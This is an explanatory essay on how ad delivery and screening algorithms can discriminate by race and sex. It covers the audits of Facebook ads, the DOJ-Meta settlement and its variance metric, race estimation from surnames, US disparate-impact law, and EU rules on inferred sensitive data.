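Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, measured this by buying ads. Facebook told advertisers the sex and region of the people who saw an ad but not their race, so the researchers arranged for region to reveal race. They took North Carolina's voter records, which include race, and uploaded a list of about 900,000 White voters from one set of regions and 892,000 Black voters from another. They could then count a viewer in Raleigh as White and a viewer in Charlotte as Black. About a tenth of the viewers were in other regions and could not be classified.

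They advertised 11 kinds of job to this list, each with five different pictures, during the same 24 hours and with the same bidding strategy. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 percent male and 72 percent White for lumber jobs, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 percent Black for taxi driver jobs. The researchers ran each housing ad twice, swapping the regions of the two races, so that local differences in the property market would not be mistaken for racial ones. The audience was 51 percent Black for some housing ads and more than 72 percent Black for others.

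Competition from other advertisers can't explain these differences, because all the job ads competed for the same people at the same time. The platform also didn't have to wait for users' reactions. In a separate test, the researchers made pictures almost completely transparent, so people saw a white square while the file still contained the image. Among all adult Americans, pictures stereotypically associated with men reached an audience about 58 percent male, compared with 44 percent for those associated with women. Making the pictures invisible did not measurably change this, so software must have been classifying them.

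The experiment shows that the results were skewed, at least for these ads, but not that Facebook's model encoded anyone's race or sex. A model that had learned only which users click on pictures of forests and chainsaws could have produced the same audience for the lumber jobs.

### A limit on the difference in audiences

In June 2022, the U.S. Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement the same day. In *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the department alleged that Meta's ad delivery algorithms relied partly on traits the Act protects, such as race and sex. Meta denied wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the allegation.

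The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) restricts inputs only for advertisers. Under paragraph 9, Meta may not offer them targeting options that describe or relate to a protected trait. Meta also had to stop using its tool for finding "similar" audiences for housing ads. It had already removed age, gender and zip code from that tool, with little effect. Paragraph 10, which covers Meta's own delivery system, requires Meta to reduce the difference between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people who see it, but does not forbid any input.

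The agreement calls this difference the variance. For each group g, Meta compares two shares of impressions, an impression being one showing of one ad to one person:

variance = ½ × Σ | eligible share of g − delivered share of g |.

The eligible share is based on all the ads that people in the target audience saw in the past 30 days, and the delivered share is based only on the ad in question. If men and women each have half of the eligible impressions and an ad goes to men 90 percent of the time, as the lumber ads did, the variance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 40 percent, which means 40 percent of the ad's impressions would have to move from men to women to match the eligible split.

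Meta does not store users' race, so it estimates race from surname and zip code. The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses the formula

p(race | surname, area) ∝ p(race | surname) × p(area | race).

Suppose 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are White, and an area's share of the country's Black residents is three times its share of the country's White residents. The odds that someone there with that surname is Black are 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 2 to 1, a probability of 67 percent. If the area's ratio were reversed, the probability would be 18 percent. Meta applies a threshold of 50 percent, and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that the measured variance is sensitive to that choice.

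Guidehouse is the consulting firm that checked Meta's compliance, paid by Meta and approved by the Justice Department. The targets concern the share of housing ads whose variance stays below a limit. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions between May and August 2024:

| Variance no higher than | Required share of ads | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, by sex | 91.7% | 95.1% |
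| 5%, by sex | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10%, by estimated race | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5%, by estimated race | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met these targets with its Variance Reduction System, described in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). While an ad is running, the system repeatedly measures the variance and raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer. The part that adjusts bids never receives anyone's race or sex. According to Imana and colleagues, it receives the latest variance and a representation that summarizes the viewer.

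The system could hardly move an ad from one group to another unless the representation it uses carried information about the groups. The remedy therefore probably depends on the same kind of encoding that causes concern elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that if the system works, it has the same effect as using the demographic attributes directly.

### What the limit left out

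Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running six ads with and without it, three times each for race and for sex, which made 36 pairs. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget. They switched the system on by labeling an ad as housing, although none of the ads was about housing. In all 18 comparisons for race, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it, including 15 cases where it was below 5 percent with the system on. The improvement may look larger than it was, because the researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares and estimated them by averaging the ads that ran with the system on.

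On average, the system reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8 percent and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12 percent. In four of six comparisons for a hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less, which lawyers and philosophers call leveling down. An alternative that split an ad's budget reached more people in every group for less money, so fairness did not require these losses.

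The agreement's definitions also allow results that few people would call equal. Because the variance counts impressions, showing a job ad to 100 men once each and to one woman 100 times gives a variance of zero. The targets count ads, so an ad with a million impressions counts the same as one with a thousand. Using 32,867 political ads, Imana and colleagues estimated that if Meta left the largest 19 percent of ads unadjusted, as the race target permits, 79 percent of all impressions would not be subject to the limit. They don't claim that Meta did this, only that the published figures could not show it.

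Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where the targets do not apply. Without the system, the hair-product ad went to Black users 60 to 65 percent of the time. This fell to 43 to 44 percent when the ad was labeled as housing, but only to 55 to 60 percent when it was labeled as a job or credit ad. The result comes from one ad in three repetitions, but it suggests that the voluntary version does much less. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system ignores disability, national origin, and combinations such as race and sex.

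Court oversight was due to last until June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The agreement does not require Meta to keep the system after its term ends. Meta generally requires job and financial ads, as well as housing ads, to target all genders and ages 18 to 65 and over, according to *Ads and Commerce*, its guide for software developers.

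The dispute over ad delivery has moved to other kinds of ads. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., alleging that it steers ads for for-profit colleges toward Black users and ads for public colleges toward White users. MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Discriminatory College Ads* reports that the evidence comes from an audit by researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* let the case go ahead in July 2025. The ruling means the alleged conduct would break local law, but the group still has to prove that it happened.

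### Treatment and impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, and a plaintiff usually has to prove intent. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. In employment cases, the plaintiff first shows that a particular practice causes the difference. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that serves the employer equally well.

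The Justice Department accused Meta of both disparate treatment and disparate impact. For disparate treatment, it argued that Meta intentionally classified users by protected traits and designed algorithms that relied on those classifications. This argument is harder to make when nobody chose to use the trait. If a résumé model learns to recognize race from colleges and wording, nobody chose race as an input, and the employer may not know that the model uses it. Even if the employer finds out later, that may not be enough to show intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that intentional discrimination requires a lawmaker to have acted because of a harmful effect on a group, not merely in spite of it.

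Disparate impact fits better because a plaintiff can prove it without examining the model's internals. Some research on medical images would support the last step of such a case, which is showing that a less harmful alternative exists. Brown and colleagues found models for detecting enlarged hearts that were as accurate as the original and had a smaller racial gap.

The ban on disparate treatment also limits the ways to fix a model that makes more errors for one group than another. Setting a separate cut-off score for each group can narrow the gap, but in hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race or sex. An employer may have to replace the model instead.

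*Mobley v. Workday* involved both theories. Workday sells software that employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him. In July 2024, the federal court in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because he had not plausibly alleged that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. It allowed the disparate-impact claims, reasoning that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. In May 2025, it let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim.

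In June 2026, a judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). These claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge replied that this reasoning would expose the company to the laws of all 50 states, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. To win on disparate impact, Mobley has to show that the software screened out some groups more than others, but not what it had inferred about anyone.

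The federal government has withdrawn from this kind of case. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and in December 2025 the Justice Department deleted them from its regulations for organizations that receive its funding. The order's supporters argue that liability for unequal results pushes employers toward racial balancing, and that such balancing is itself unequal treatment. Since an executive order cannot repeal a statute, workers like Mobley can still sue under the employment laws. Brody (2025) argues in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* that state consumer protection law can fill part of the gap, as in the suit over college ads. But private plaintiffs rarely have access to the company data that a federal agency can demand.

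### Rules for clinics and insurers

A federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, forbids hospitals and other organizations that receive federal health funding to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools." The term covers everything from paper flowcharts to neural networks. Since May 2025, these organizations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use "input variables or factors that measure" race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

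The duty to search fits the old kidney formula well, because race was one of its terms, but it fits a chest X-ray network badly. The network's input is an image, and no variable in it measures race, even though a probe can predict race from the network's internal representation. A hospital could therefore complete its search without examining the network for race, though the general ban would still apply if the network led the hospital to discriminate. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parent regulation's protections for gender identity but left the duties concerning race, age and disability in place.

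A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers from using outside consumer data, such as credit or shopping records, or models built on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate. The law does not require insurers to ask customers their race. In September 2023, the state's insurance regulator published a draft rule that would have life insurers estimate applicants' race, using a version of Meta's method that adds first names. Insurers would then compare approval rates and prices for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with those for White applicants. If approval rates differed by at least five percentage points and the difference was statistically significant, or if prices differed by at least 5 percent, the insurer would have to test which variables were responsible.

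The draft addresses inferred attributes more directly than the health rule does, because it tests decisions and would therefore detect a proxy that nobody had listed. The test would miss cases where an insurer's model treats people differently by race in ways that cancel out on average, and an insurer that found a difference of four points would not have to do any further work.

### Europe protects what data can reveal

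The EU's GDPR forbids organizations from processing data "revealing" race, political opinions, religion or union membership, as well as data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The list does not include age, sex or income.

In August 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in case C-184/20 that this protection extends to data that reveal such a trait only indirectly. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of their spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published part of each declaration online. A reader can usually deduce the person's sexual orientation from that name, so the Court held that publishing it was processing sensitive data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court added that the ban applies whether or not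 the deduction is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to learn the trait.

Those two points suit unrequested attributes much better than the American requirement of intent does. Taken literally, however, they would make data sensitive whenever some model could deduce a listed trait from them, which could cover almost all personal data. Neural networks can predict race from heart scans, and language models can often infer personal details from a few comments. The Lithuanian case involved a deduction that any reader could make, but the Court has not said how accurate a prediction must be, or how much computing it may take, before the original data count as revealing the trait.

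Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that categorize individuals from biometric data, such as faces or gait, to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban depends on what a system is for, so Song and Shmatikov's sex classifier would not fall under it merely because its representation also contained information about race. A probe that a shop trained on that representation to sort its customers by race would be banned. Song and Shmatikov recommended a similar approach. The ban does not cover inferences about sex or age, and ordinarily would not cover a language model that infers someone's religion from their messages, because the content of a message is not biometric data.

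Article 10(5) of the Act also makes an exception to the GDPR. It lets providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software and many medical devices, process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them.

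### The data an audit needs

All these rules are hard to apply because testing whether a model treats people differently by race requires knowing or guessing the race of the people in the test, which the law often discourages. American lenders, for example, generally may not ask applicants their race except for home loans, so federal regulators have estimated it from names and addresses to check for discrimination in car loans.

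The case for collecting or estimating the attribute is that leaving it unknown hides a model's bias without protecting people from it. Meta could reduce the racial skew in its housing ads only after it began to estimate race. Few approved medical AI devices come with results by race, as Bissoto and colleagues noted, so a hospital usually can't tell whether a device works equally well for all its patients. If patients' race isn't recorded, a model can still pick it up from an X-ray, but an auditor can't compare the model's results across racial groups.

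One objection is that a table linking people to their race, religion or health could be used to harm them. A company may gather the data for an audit, and its marketing department or a hostile government may later use it for something else. Another objection is that the estimates are systematically wrong. In the surname example, a Black person in a mostly White area had an estimated 18 percent probability of being Black, so an audit would count that person as White. If a model treats Black people in such areas differently, the audit will tend to miss it. Estimation also requires census tables of race by surname and neighborhood, which some countries, such as France, do not compile. Some people also object to a company assigning them a race at all, even for their own protection.

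A company that measures a racial gap in its decisions creates evidence against itself, and if it then adjusts those decisions by race, it may face a claim of disparate treatment. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against measuring the gap. The federal retreat further weakens the incentive to test, because a company that expects no inspection has less to gain from testing itself.

These objections carry different weight at different stages, because an audit needs the attribute for a test sample, but the model does not need it in daily use. A separate body can collect the labels from volunteers, hold them and report only totals, which removes much of the risk of misuse. Meta's system partly follows this approach, measuring race only in aggregate and adding random noise to protect individuals. But the aggregation and noise make the results harder for outsiders to check, and Guidehouse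 had to build artificial data to examine Meta's calculations.

Some tests don't require knowing any real applicant's race because they swap a cue, such as the name on a résumé. An X-ray has no cue that is as easy to swap. The outside audits of Facebook used data from people who had already stated their race to the government. North Carolina is one of the few states that ask for race on the voter registration form and make the answers public. Without those records, neither Ali's group nor Imana's could have measured racial skew in the same way.
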